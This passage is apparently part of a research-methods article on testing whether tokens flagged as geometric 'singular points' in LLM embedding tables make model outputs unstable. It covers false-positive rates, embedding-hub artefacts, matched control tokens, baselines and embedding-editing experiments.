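Uneven sampling can also bend the curve. Theorem 1 treats the tokens as a sample whose density varies smoothly over the shape, but vocabularies contain tight groups of tokens. The poster associates one part of GPT-2's distribution of dimensions with numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions. If a growing ball around some token reaches such a group at radius 3.9, the token count jumps there even if the underlying shape is flat.

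### Rejections against chance

Under the null hypothesis, a well-calibrated test at the 0.001 level flags one token in a thousand. The table compares the preprint's counts with that rate. Its probabilities assume independent tokens, which is only roughly true because neighbouring tokens share most of their neighbours.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Probability of at least as many | Of these, fibre bundle rejections |
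|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 0.01 | 19 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0.32 | 0 |

Only GPT-2 has clearly more rejections than we would expect by chance. Based on the counts alone, the lists for Llemma7B and Pythia6.9B could consist almost entirely of false positives.

The sizes of the p-values are better evidence for the test. The four models have 164,543 tokens in total, and chance alone should produce very few extreme p-values among them.

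| p-value below | Expected by chance | In the published lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 165 | 195 |
| 0.0001 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.00001 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.16 | 7 |

The smallest p-value, for "clojure" in Llemma7B, is 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. The probability of getting a value that small by chance among 32,016 tokens is about 1 in 7,000, so the lists probably contain some tokens with unusual neighbourhoods, along with many that are there by chance. Alternatively, the test may make small p-values smaller than they should be. This could happen, for example, if it treated the neighbour counts at successive radii as independent, because those counts overlap.

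Both tables rest on the assumption that the p-values are uncorrected. The preprint describes the smallest p-value for each test as "accounting for multiple testing", which could refer to the thousands of tokens or just to the different radii checked around each one. The smallest values in its summary match those in the full lists apart from rounding, so either all the listed values are corrected or none are. If the correction covered the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no rejections, and all 195 would be reliable. But such a correction is hard to reconcile with the four counts, which are all very close to a thousandth of the vocabulary. Reading the released code and running it on 50,000 artificial points from a smooth shape would settle the question. About 50 flagged points would mean that the p-values are uncorrected, and almost none would mean that a correction is built in.

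If the p-values are uncorrected, a researcher has to correct them for the number of tests. The Bonferroni method divides the desired error rate by that number. Limiting the probability of any false positive in a model to 5% requires a threshold of 0.05/50,257, or about 1 in a million, for GPT-2, and about 1.6 in a million for the models with 32,016 tokens. Only 7 of the 195 listed tokens pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged tokens. With that share set at 5%, it keeps 15 of the listed tokens.

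| Model | Pass both corrections | Pass only Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "Xan", "chemist" | |
| Llemma7B | "clojure", "agu", a Cyrillic token | "custom", "kW", a piece of LaTeX code |
| Mistral7B | "CV" | "ember", a Korean character |
| Pythia6.9B | "psychotic" | a string of punctuation, "1990", "tiene" |

"Ember", the token at the centre of the preprint's main picture, fails the stricter correction, although narrowly.

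Random errors should raise slopes about as often as they lower them, but only 23 of the 195 fibre bundle rejections across the four models are rises. Either many of the falls are real, or the test favours falls, perhaps because the curves bend gradually, as they do for the strip. In both cases, a smooth shape with an edge can produce falls like the other 172. "Xan" in GPT-2 is the only token that passes a correction and also has a fibre bundle rejection.

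Robinson and colleagues report 13 fibre bundle rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones, but they write that rejections are more frequent at larger radii. They take the claimed pattern as consistent with the idea that singular points reflect words with several meanings. The pattern holds for Llemma7B and Mistral7B, but those two models contribute only four tokens in total.

False flags dilute the effect measured in a behavioural experiment. If 165 of the 195 flags were false and falsely flagged tokens behaved like ordinary ones, the measured difference would be about 15% of the true one, and detecting it would take roughly 40 times as many tokens as with perfect labels. The Bonferroni correction removes most of this dilution but leaves only one to three tokens per model. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves two to six, which is still too few to compare averages.

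### How short rows inflate the dimension

The second problem with the label is that, according to Quemy, the very high dimension estimates come from a hub of short embedding rows near the origin. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If most rows have length 1, two of them are therefore about 1.41 (√2) apart, while each is only 1 from the origin. A row of length close to zero is then nearer to every ordinary row than the ordinary rows are to one another.

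This makes the same few short rows the nearest neighbours of thousands of tokens, all at almost the same distance, which raises the estimated dimension. For a single token, TwoNN, one of the two main methods that Quemy uses, estimates the dimension as 1/log μ, where μ is the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. With neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate is about 10. With two of these hub rows at 1.000 and 1.002, it is about 500. The test by Robinson and colleagues counts the neighbours within a ball around the token. This count rises sharply when the ball reaches the hub rows, which gives a steep slope at small radii.

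When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's rows, the median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of the 4,000 sampled tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At larger radii, where few neighbours are hub rows, the median rose only from 46 to 57. The short rows themselves had a median dimension of only 14 under a separate estimator based on 20 neighbours, so the high values did not vanish because the tokens that had them were deleted. The inflated tokens were mainly the longest rows, as expected from the geometry. Of the longest quarter, 54% had a dimension above 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter.

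Quemy's controls show that the length of the removed rows matters, not just their number. On eight of eleven embedding tables, removing the shortest tenth of rows cut a whole-table estimate by 41% to 90%, while removing a random tenth raised it by 6% to 10%. A small part of the hub is enough to cause the whole inflation, as Quemy found by putting back a random quarter of the removed short rows. For Pythia-160M, a small relative of Pythia-6.9B, the estimate had fallen from 27 to 10, and returning these rows brought it back to 26. For the large open model GLM-4.7, it had fallen from 71 to 18 and then rose to 78.

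These controls apply to whole-table estimates, not to the token-by-token test, and the experiment of returning rows left out GPT-2. GPT-2's whole-table estimate hardly responds to the hub anyway, falling only from 15 to 13, probably because the estimate is a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. If half the tokens had dimension 10 and half had 500, the harmonic mean would be about 20. The test by Robinson and colleagues lacks a simple control, which would be to remove a random tenth of GPT-2's rows and check that the median stays near 507.

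Quemy's simulation is less convincing than the experiments on real tables. It placed points from a shape of known dimension in a 768-dimensional space and added an artificial hub. Even when the hub made up a fifth of the rows, the median dimension estimate across regions of the table stayed at the known value, so the simulation did not reproduce the inflation. This is possibly because points on a low-dimensional shape are close enough together to remain each other's nearest neighbours. Real tables must differ from the simulated ones in some way that affects the estimate and that the geometric argument does not identify.

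The hub still undermines one of the preprint's main arguments. Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold because the local dimension varies so much within each. In Quemy's eleven tables, which include GPT-2, the typical region has a dimension within about 10% of the whole-table value once the short rows are removed. Much of the variation therefore comes from measuring distances in a table with a few very short rows. Quemy did not study Llemma7B or Mistral7B, but Llemma7B's values look suspicious for another reason. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile of its estimated dimension at small radii are all 4,096, the number of coordinates in each row. No shape in that space can have a higher dimension, so the estimate has probably reached its upper limit.

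The correction helps the preprint in one respect. GPT-2 had failed the conditions of Theorem 2 at small radii because its estimated dimension was too high. With the estimate corrected from 389 to 41, the theorem requires only 110 output tokens, and GPT-2 meets the numerical conditions.

In the hub study, removing short rows barely changes the flags, with 3 rejections before and 2 after. Quemy describes these as genuine rejections that remain unexplained, but 4 would be expected by chance in 4,000 tests at the 0.001 level. The sample is too small to show whether strong flags survive the removal. It would be quick to check this directly on the 15 tokens that pass Benjamini-Hochberg, because the test needs only the distances from those tokens, which is 15 rows instead of four full matrices.

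### Making the label usable

A researcher should finalize the list before measuring any behaviour and record every setting used to make it: the exact model version, distance measure, range of radii, threshold and hypothesis under test. Three ranges, two distance measures, three thresholds and two hypotheses give 36 possible lists. If the label had no relation to behaviour, about two would still show a link at the 5% level, and testing several measures of stability would produce more. Each model should have its own list, since the flagged tokens differ between models, even between Llemma7B and Mistral7B, which have identical vocabularies.

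The list should identify tokens by their vocabulary ID, not by their text. "Laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice in the preprint's list for GPT-2, because different entries can look the same in print. Nine entries across the other three models are listed only by descriptions such as "Chinese character". Anyone who wants to use those tokens has to run the test again.

People choose the range of radii partly by eye, so it needs particular attention. Quemy's median of 507 for GPT-2 differs from the preprint's 389 partly because Quemy used the default range in the released code. Running the test with several ranges shows which flags depend on that choice. Overlapping ranges use many of the same neighbours, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. It also helps to repeat the test after removing different random tenths of the other tokens, and again after removing the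 tenth with the shortest rows. A flag that disappears in most of the random removals depends on a few neighbours. If a flag survives the random removals but disappears when the short rows are removed, the hub is the likely cause.

Another check is to use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two rows and so has the same effect as scaling every row to length one. In Quemy's study this gave GPT-2 a median dimension of 24 with the 20-neighbour estimator, the same as removing the short rows. For Pythia6.9B, both methods reduced the whole-table estimate from 78 to 15. But cosine distance can also create problems. GLM-4.7 has 485 rows of almost zero length that all point the same way, so scaling puts them at practically a single point, and one of Quemy's dimension estimates rose from 71 to 90. Scaling can also make two separate strands of tokens overlap if one lies behind the other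 as seen from the origin. A flag that appears only under cosine distance may therefore come from the scaling, so a flag is more credible if it appears under both distances.

A yes-or-no label discards information. In GPT-2, "youngster" is flagged with a p-value of 0.000987, but a token at 0.00101 would not be. Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, so unflagged tokens are not known to be regular. A continuous score avoids the cut-off, such as the logarithm of the new slope divided by the old one. This gives −0.9 for the first change in the "$" example and +1.0 for the second, with negative scores marking falls in slope and positive scores marking rises. Unlike a p-value, the score does not become more extreme just because a token has more neighbours and a more precise slope. A researcher can compute it for the whole vocabulary and check whether output divergence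 increases with it, instead of relying on a few dozen flagged tokens.

Finally, the researcher should run the detector on artificial tables whose singular points are known. These should have as many points and coordinates as the real table, with some noise and a hub of short rows. One table should contain a smooth shape without edges, to measure the false positive rate. Another should contain a thin strip, which should trigger the manifold test but not the fibre bundle test. A third should contain two sheets that cross, to measure how many of the planted singular points the test finds and how far the flagged tokens lie from the crossing. The planted shapes should cover a range of dimensions, because nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension become too low as the true dimension rises. In Quemy's calibration without a hub, a true dimension of 15 was estimated as 14, but 80 was estimated as 45.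 The researcher can then set the threshold for the real table at the p-value where the smooth table produces at most one flag.

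## Choosing comparison tokens and random baselines

Once the list of singular tokens is final, the researcher needs regular tokens to compare them with. These should resemble the singular tokens in every other respect that could affect the model's answers.

### What else could make a flagged token behave oddly

| Property | How it could affect the output | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Row length | A long row outweighs the updates that the layers add to it | Compute it from the embedding table |
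| Frequency | The model has had less practice with rare tokens | Count tokens in the training text |
| Word fragment | The next token mostly has to complete the word | Compare the token with a word list |
| Start of a word | Tokens that include a leading space occur in different contexts | Read it from the vocabulary |
| Number of senses | More continuations fit an ambiguous word | Count entries in WordNet |
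| Under-training | The row may still be close to its random starting values | See the next subsection |

Coding these properties token by token is better than relying on published summaries of the lists. Robinson and colleagues write that GPT-2's flagged tokens can only appear at the beginning of words, but they mark only 45 of the 68 (66%) this way in their table. That percentage is hard to interpret without the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary, which might be about the same. They also describe Pythia6.9B's flagged tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, although about half are whole words, such as "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "chairman".

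Token frequency is easiest to measure for the Pythia models. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them, provides tools for reconstructing the exact training data, so a researcher can count how often each token occurred. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, all eight model sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so one set of counts works for all of them. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so its token counts have to come from a public imitation of that text.

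### Under-trained tokens

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo describe an automatic way to find under-trained tokens, which starts with a score computed from the model's weights. In an untied model, the input row of a token that never occurs in training stays at its small starting values or shrinks, so a short row is a sign that the token may be under-trained. In a tied model, training keeps changing that row because it lowers the token's output score in every context. The rows of unused tokens therefore end up pointing in similar directions, and a token is suspect if its row points in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

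Land and Bartolo then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and give the model three prompts that ask it to repeat each token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all three. The test confirmed 49 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 Medium, 14 of 993 in Pythia and 53 of 637 in version 0.3 of Mistral's model.

None of the examples printed in *Fishing for Magikarp* appears in the flagged lists, but this is weak evidence that the two groups are separate. If GPT-2's 68 flagged tokens were a random sample of its vocabulary, the expected overlap with 49 under-trained tokens would be

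68 × 49 / 50,257 ≈ 0.07 tokens.

We would therefore expect no overlap by chance, and even one shared token would be notable. GPT-2 Medium also has a different embedding table from the smallest GPT-2, so a researcher should compute the score for the exact model under study, then check whether the flagged tokens as a group have unusually suspicious values.

Some flagged tokens look as if they could be under-trained. Mistral7B's list includes a control character that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and a raw byte that the tokenizer uses to spell out characters that have no token of their own. Pythia6.9B's list has "carboh", "ridic" and "redund", which resemble "taxp", one of the under-trained Pythia tokens. A tokenizer builds long tokens by joining shorter ones. Once it has a token for a whole word, the fragment it built that token from stays in the vocabulary but may almost never be used.

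Failing to repeat a token is itself odd behaviour, so if singular points cause such failures, excluding every token that fails the repetition prompts would remove the tokens that show the effect. It is safer to match on the score from the weights, which requires no prompting, and to report the results both with and without the confirmed tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* proposes another prompt-free score, based on the output table. It recovered one well-known glitch token in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but a single success doesn't show how many such tokens it misses.

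### Matching each singular token

Two of the properties are yes-or-no questions, and controls should match on them exactly: whether the token starts a word, and whether it is a fragment. For the others, a researcher can compute a distance between a singular token v and each candidate c,

D(v, c)² = Σⱼ ((xⱼ(v) − xⱼ(c)) / sⱼ)²,

where xⱼ is the j-th property and sⱼ is its standard deviation over the vocabulary. The properties are row length, the under-training score, and the logarithms of frequency and number of senses. The logarithm makes the gap between 100 and 1,000 occurrences count for much more than the gap between 100,000 and 101,000. WordNet has no entries for fragments, so for those the number of different words that contain the fragment can replace the number of senses.

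The five candidates with the smallest distances become the controls. A limit on the difference in each property, such as a quarter of a standard deviation, prevents close matches on three properties from offsetting a bad match on the fourth. Some tokens, such as the control character, will have no acceptable controls. The researcher should list these tokens and drop them before measuring any behaviour.

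Suppose the singular token is "donor", which the test flags in GPT-2. Plausible controls are "sponsor", "tenant" and "buyer", if each is a single token with a leading space and is similar to "donor" in frequency, row length and number of senses. An unflagged token isn't known to be regular, so it also makes sense to avoid candidates that the test nearly flagged.

Comparison tokens need to be matched on row length, because row length can affect the output directly, and a difference in stability could otherwise come from length alone. However, row length also influences, through the hub, the geometry that the test measures, so matching on it may remove part of the contrast in geometry.

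### Prompts that fit either token

The claim under test is about equivalent wordings, so each prompt should come in two versions with a slot for the token:

- "The hospital wrote to the ___ about the delay. The letter was"
- "About the delay, the hospital sent the ___ a letter. It was"

"Donor", "sponsor", "tenant" and "buyer" all fit both. For each token, the researcher computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions at the end of the two versions and averages it over many such pairs. The researcher then subtracts the mean for the five controls from the singular token's average. Because all six tokens appear in the same sentences, differences between sentences cancel out.

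Fragments such as "carboh" leave little choice for the next token, so the prompt should include the whole word and a few more after it before the measurement.

A word can be grammatical in the slot but still unexpected, and an unexpected word may disrupt the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to singular points. Researchers can check for this by recording the probability the model assigns to each candidate token immediately before reading the slot. In a model with untied embeddings, the token's row in the input embedding matrix doesn't affect this probability, because the model hasn't read the token yet. Matching comparison tokens on this probability therefore cannot hide an effect of the input embedding.

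### The gap between the two leading candidates

Prompts also differ in how close the model is to changing its answer. The margin is the score of the most likely next token minus the score of the second most likely. A margin of 0.1 means the first token is only about 1.1 times as probable as the second, so a tiny change can reverse their order.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) measured how much this matters. They had five AI agents, all running on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, discuss policy questions. The model always chose the most likely token, so an undisturbed discussion could be replayed exactly. During a replay, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai added a displacement to the residual stream in a late layer while the model was generating one token they had selected. They counted a branch if any of the next ten tokens changed.

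Across five policy scenarios, 542 of 3,640 trials at low-margin positions (14.9%) branched, compared with 3 of 1,820 (0.16%) at high-margin positions. All three high-margin branches occurred in one agent's turn, at the largest displacement. The trials are far from independent because they repeat many displacements at a few positions in only ten turns. But low-margin positions branched more often in all ten turns, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the margin made no difference.

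High-margin positions might consist mostly of punctuation, which is easy to predict. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai therefore repeated the comparison with tokens that carry content, and found 136 branches in 1,260 low-margin trials and none in 1,260 high-margin trials. When they changed the margin itself, displacements in the direction that narrows it fastest caused branches in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for equally long displacements in the opposite direction.

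A flagged token could look unstable only because its prompts happen to end at close choices, where the margin is small. Comparing only prompts with similar margins can hide a real effect, because the margin at the end of a prompt depends on the token in the slot. If singular tokens cause instability by narrowing the margin, matching on it removes the difference the experiment is meant to detect. It is better to measure each sentence's margin with the control tokens in the slot and group the sentences by that value. If singular tokens are less stable even in sentences with large margins, close choices can't be the whole explanation.

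### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | If singular tokens still stand out, this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Every token being equally unstable | All the properties in the first table |
| Matched tokens | The matched properties, as far as they were measured well | Properties nobody measured |
| Shuffled labels | A chance difference between the groups | Any real difference other than geometry |
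| Random directions of equal length | A response to any disturbance of that size | A response to any meaningful direction |
| Untrained network | Tokenization, architecture or the prompts alone | Anything the network learned in training |

Random tokens are useful mainly for comparison with matched tokens. If singular tokens differ from random tokens but not from matched tokens, the matched properties explain the difference.

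To shuffle the labels, the researcher picks one of the six tokens in each matched set at random, treats it as the singular one, and recomputes the average difference. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the range of differences that chance produces. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. Shuffling across the whole vocabulary instead would break the matching by mixing rare fragments with common words. A small p-value is evidence that the label is related to stability, but it doesn't establish the cause.

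The Pythia project provides a checkpoint from step 0, before any training, which can serve as the untrained network. Used unchanged, it shows whether the prompts and tokenization produce a difference by themselves. Putting the trained embedding table into this network is more informative. If singular tokens still stand out, the cause is some property of their embedding rows, such as length, that affects even an untrained network. An untrained network gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so its divergences may be tiny, and the comparison should use differences divided by their standard deviation.

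### Why random directions are a weak baseline

Some experiments shift a vector inside the model, and researchers often compare the effect with that of random shifts of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. With English prompts, shifting the residual stream along this direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random shifts of the same length.

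The contrast is large partly because of the number of dimensions. The model's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.022. A random push therefore moves the vector only about 2% as far towards Chinese as a targeted push of the same length. The control shows that the size of a push alone is not enough to switch the language, which is unsurprising. Almost any direction that the network uses would look special compared with random ones.

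Srivastav found that random pushes caused some language drift in the late layers of the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, so each layer and model needs its own control.

A better control for singular tokens is the difference between the rows of two regular tokens, rescaled to the length of the displacement from the singular token to its neighbour. The network has learned to distinguish the two regular tokens, so it should respond to their difference. If the displacement has no more effect than this control, there is no evidence that the singular point matters.

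The representation in *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) allows similarly strict controls. It is a learned set of directions that together describe how a model's internal vectors shift when the meaning of a sentence changes, with each shift using only a few of them. An inactive control pushes along a learned direction that the shift does not use. A shuffled control uses the directions selected for a different sentence. Unlike a random vector, both controls come from the same learning procedure as the directions under test. For singular tokens, the equivalent of the shuffled control is to apply one token's displacement to another.

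### Equal length and unequal effect

Two changes of the same length can have different effects on the output. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this in ten open models. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores, and its singular directions are unrelated to singular tokens. Xu changed the final vector within the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least, and compared the results with random changes of the same length. These changes moved the scores less than the random ones did, but changed the next-token distribution several times as much on average.

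The reason is that only a few tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.2 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.2 changes the probabilities to about 0.6 and 0.4. The same changes to two tokens with probabilities of one in a million have almost no effect, although the scores have moved just as far. For small changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is approximately

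½ Σₜ pₜ (δₜ − δ̄)²,

where δₜ is the change in the score of token t and δ̄ is the average change, weighted by probability. Likely tokens dominate this sum. The directions that Xu tested carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates, which also connects this result to the margin.

The effect varied widely around this average. Depending on the model, the distribution changed more than it did under random changes in only 47% to 68% of the documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess damage to the model's predictions. A few prompts could dominate an experiment on singular tokens in the same way, so researchers should report the median as well as the mean. To compare sensitivity between tokens, they should also apply the same set of displacements to a singular token and its controls. Otherwise, one token may seem more sensitive just because its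 displacements happened to favour the leading candidates.

### How large an effect the lists can detect

Each singular token gives one number, its instability minus the mean for its controls. The standardized effect is the average of these numbers divided by their standard deviation. With n tokens, a two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

(1.96 + 0.84) / √n.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For GPT-2's 68 tokens, dividing their sum, 2.80, by the square root of 68 gives about 0.34. With very few tokens, the formula's result is too low because the standard deviation is uncertain. The following values allow for that.

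| Singular tokens in the experiment | n | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| All four published lists | 195 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2's full list | 68 | 0.34 |
| All that pass Benjamini-Hochberg | 15 | 0.78 |
| All that pass Bonferroni | 7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2's that pass either correction | 2 | More than 11 |

An effect of 0.34 is moderate, but about 50 of the 68 flagged tokens may be false positives. If only the other 18 have an effect, it must average about 1.3 standard deviations among them for the average over all 68 to reach 0.34. With just the two tokens that survive correction, no realistic effect is detectable. Shuffling labels doesn't help, because there are only 36 ways to choose one singular token from each of two sets of six. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/36, or 0.028, in a one-sided test and twice that in a two-sided one.

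Using more controls for each singular token improves precision a little. If singular and regular tokens vary equally, the variance of each difference is proportional to 1 + 1/k with k controls. Moving from one control to five reduces the standard deviation by 23%, but moving from five to twenty reduces it by only another 6%. More prompts make each token's average more precise but do not add tokens, so running 100 prompts on each of 68 tokens gives at most 68 independent results, not 6,800.

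With a continuous score for 2,000 tokens, a researcher could detect a correlation of about 0.06 between singularity and instability, or 0.4% of the variation. At that size, measurement error is a bigger problem than chance, because a small error in measuring frequency or number of senses could produce the same correlation.

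## Changing the embeddings: swaps, smoothing and moved neighbours

A comparison with matched tokens can show that flagged tokens give less stable responses, but not that the geometry is responsible. To test that, a researcher has to change the embedding table and run the same prompts again. The four proposed edits are to give a flagged token the vector of a near-synonym, to smooth its vector towards its neighbours, to move its neighbours while leaving its own vector alone, and to move the neighbours of a regular token until the test flags it. The experiments described below altered vectors for other purposes, and none chose its tokens with a test for singular points.

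The claim predicts that removing the singular point makes the model's responses to two wordings of the same request more alike. A changed output alone is not evidence for the claim, because almost any edit to the embedding of a token in the prompt changes the output. Let J(v) be the measure used for matched tokens, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the responses to two wordings that both contain token v. The researcher computes J(v) on the same prompts with the original and edited embedding tables, and checks whether it falls after the edit.

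| Edit | What it tests in an untied model | What a tied model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the vector of v for a synonym's | Whether responses are steadier with the synonym's vector | v gets the synonym's score as a possible next token |
| Smooth the vector of v | Whether responses are steadier at positions near v | The score of v changes |
| Move the neighbours of a flagged token | Only the code, because the output cannot change | Whether the neighbours act through output scoring |
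| Make a regular token singular | Only the code, for the same reason | Whether the neighbours act through output scoring |

In a tied model such as GPT-2, the researcher should first copy the embedding table, so that the model uses one copy to read tokens and the other to score them. The copies start out identical, so this step doesn't change the outputs. Editing only the reading copy then reproduces the untied case, and editing only the scoring copy isolates the additional effect through token scoring.

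### Giving a token its synonym's vector

The swap replaces the row of the flagged token v with the row of an unflagged near-synonym u:

e′(v) = e(u).

In an untied model, replacing the embedding row for token v with the row for token u has the same effect as typing u instead of v, because the row is all that the network receives from a token. A prompt about an ember, run with the row for "spark", gives the same output as a prompt about a spark. The swap therefore needs no access to the weights. It tests whether people get steadier answers by avoiding flagged tokens.

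The control replaces a matched regular token with a synonym at about the same distance. If replacing "tenant" with "lodger" lowers J as much as replacing "ember" with "spark", there is no evidence that the flag matters. If the synonym doesn't fit the prompts, the swap is not a valid test, because J then reflects a change of subject.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a similar swap that replaces a token with its nearest neighbour in embedding space. The method compares whole distributions of responses instead of single responses. But the nearest neighbour is a risky choice. Quemy found that in the open model Qwen 3.8-27B, 99.7% of tokens outside the shortest tenth of the embedding rows have their nearest neighbour within that tenth. It is safer to take the synonym from a thesaurus and check its distance afterwards.

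### Smoothing a flagged vector

Smoothing moves the vector e of a flagged token part of the way towards n̄, the mean of its k nearest neighbours:

e′ = (1 − t)e + t n̄.

The dose t runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the vector with the mean. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, so the researcher then restores the original length:

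e″ = ‖e‖ × e′/‖e′‖.

After each step, the researcher reruns the geometric test on the token and on its neighbours, whose neighbour counts have also changed. The edit has failed if the test still flags the token, or if it flags some of the neighbours instead.

The choice of neighbours matters because the short rows in the hub can be closer to a token than any related word. In an invented example with three coordinates, a token has the vector (1, 0, 0), and two related tokens lie at (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, 0, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, and each related token is 1.2 away from the first. Two short rows at (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1) are only 1.005 away, so they are the nearest neighbours by ordinary distance. Smoothing towards their mean with t = 0.25 mostly shortens the vector, by 25%. Restoring the length then undoes almost all of the edit and leaves the vector turned by little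 more than 1°. Smoothing towards the two related tokens with the same t turns it by 12°.

How much this matters depends on the table. In GPT-2, no row is shorter than half the median length, but Pythia6.9B has 379 such rows. Quemy also found that all 36 of Pythia6.9B's confirmed under-trained tokens are in the shortest tenth of the rows. An average over Euclidean neighbours could therefore include vectors that the model barely learned.

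Choosing neighbours by cosine distance avoids most of this. It can still select a row with a small norm that happens to point in a similar direction, so the researcher should exclude near-zero rows and any confirmed under-trained tokens before averaging.

Even with good neighbours, smoothing works better at some singular points than at others. At the tip of a thorn, all the neighbours lie on one side, so smoothing moves the token back into the body of the shape. Where two lines cross, the neighbours lie on all four arms and their mean is the crossing itself, so smoothing would barely move a token there. The researcher could average the neighbours on only one of the lines, but if the lines correspond to two senses of a word, this favours one sense. For example, a "mole" vector smoothed towards "birthmark" may work badly in prompts about spies.

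### Moving the neighbours instead

The third edit keeps the flagged token fixed and uses the construction given earlier to respace its neighbours so that their number grows at one steady rate with distance. In an untied model, J should change only by rounding error, which the researcher can estimate by running the unedited model twice. A larger change means the code is wrong or a prompt contains a moved neighbour.

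In a tied model, the researcher makes the same moves in the scoring copy and looks for a change in J. The control should move the same neighbours by the same lengths without affecting the flag. The test at v uses only distances from v, so sliding a neighbour sideways along a sphere centred on v changes its row but not the flag. A sideways move can still change the neighbour's score by more or less than the original move did, so the control should average over many sideways directions. If J changes as much under the control as under the original moves, the change does not depend on the flag.

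The fourth edit creates a singular token by putting a kink in the count. Let R be the distance to the N-th nearest neighbour of a regular token. The researcher chooses a slope d₁ for the M nearest neighbours and a different slope d₂ for the rest, then moves the i-th neighbour directly towards or away from the token until its distance is

- R × (i/N)^(1/d₂) for neighbours beyond the M-th, and
- r × (i/M)^(1/d₁) for the M nearest, where r = R × (M/N)^(1/d₂).

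The two parts meet at radius r. Choosing d₁ above d₂ gives a fall in slope, and choosing it below d₂ gives a rise.

The moves can be small. The GPT-2 token "#", for which Robinson and colleagues estimate a slope of about 53, has roughly 256 neighbours within a radius of 3.9. If the original count follows a straight line, changing the slope to 50 for the nearest 64 neighbours and 20 for the others moves no neighbour by more than about 0.16, which is less than 5% of its distance from "#". The edit has failed if the test still doesn't flag "#" or if it also flags many of the moved tokens. The control is again to move the neighbours sideways by the same distances.

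Moving neighbours also shows a limit of smoothing. Suppose smoothing a token's embedding removes its flag and lowers J. The researcher could repeat the same edit but also move the token's neighbours with it and other tokens out of the way, so that the flag stays. In an untied model, J would fall by exactly the same amount, because the prompt contains the same edited vector in both cases. Smoothing can therefore show that one position is steadier than another, but not that losing the flag caused the difference.

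### Separating geometry from meaning

Any edit that moves a token's own vector also changes the token's meaning in the model. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) show how large this side effect can be in the closest real experiment, reported in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They edited the embedding rows of 301 words in Google's open Gemma-3 models. They built 28 directions of meaning, each from ten pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". To get each direction, they took the difference between the two vectors in each pair, scaled the ten differences to equal length and averaged them.

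They then moved each word's vector along one of these directions by 0.35 times its length and rescaled it to its original length. If the direction is at right angles to the vector, this turns the vector by about 19°. Before and after the edit, they asked the model which of the two opposites it associated more with the word, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers.

Moving a word along one direction also changed the models' answers about other directions. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made it more kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs, and they were smaller in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the shift of 0.35 because preliminary tests suggested that it preserved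 a word's definition and kept the output coherent. An edit can therefore preserve a word's definition while changing its associations, and a change in either could affect how a model responds to two wordings.

They divided the probability of one answer by the sum of both probabilities, so the result depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. In a tied model, moving the row of "winter" may also change the score of "winter" as a next token, but that change doesn't affect the measure. Researchers working with a tied model can use the same approach by comparing only tokens whose rows have not moved.

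#### Displacement-matched controls

A control for smoothing should move the vector equally far without removing the flag. Matching the distance alone is not enough, as a correction to earlier work on GPT-2 shows. In an interim research report, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that pushing an internal vector towards another real vector changed the output more than pushing it in random directions. They got each direction by subtracting the original vector from a target vector, so every push also removed some of the original. Daniel Lee (2024) judged the random baselines flawed for that reason and proposed random directions that do not involve the original vector. Heimersheim has since written that he is less confident in the finding.

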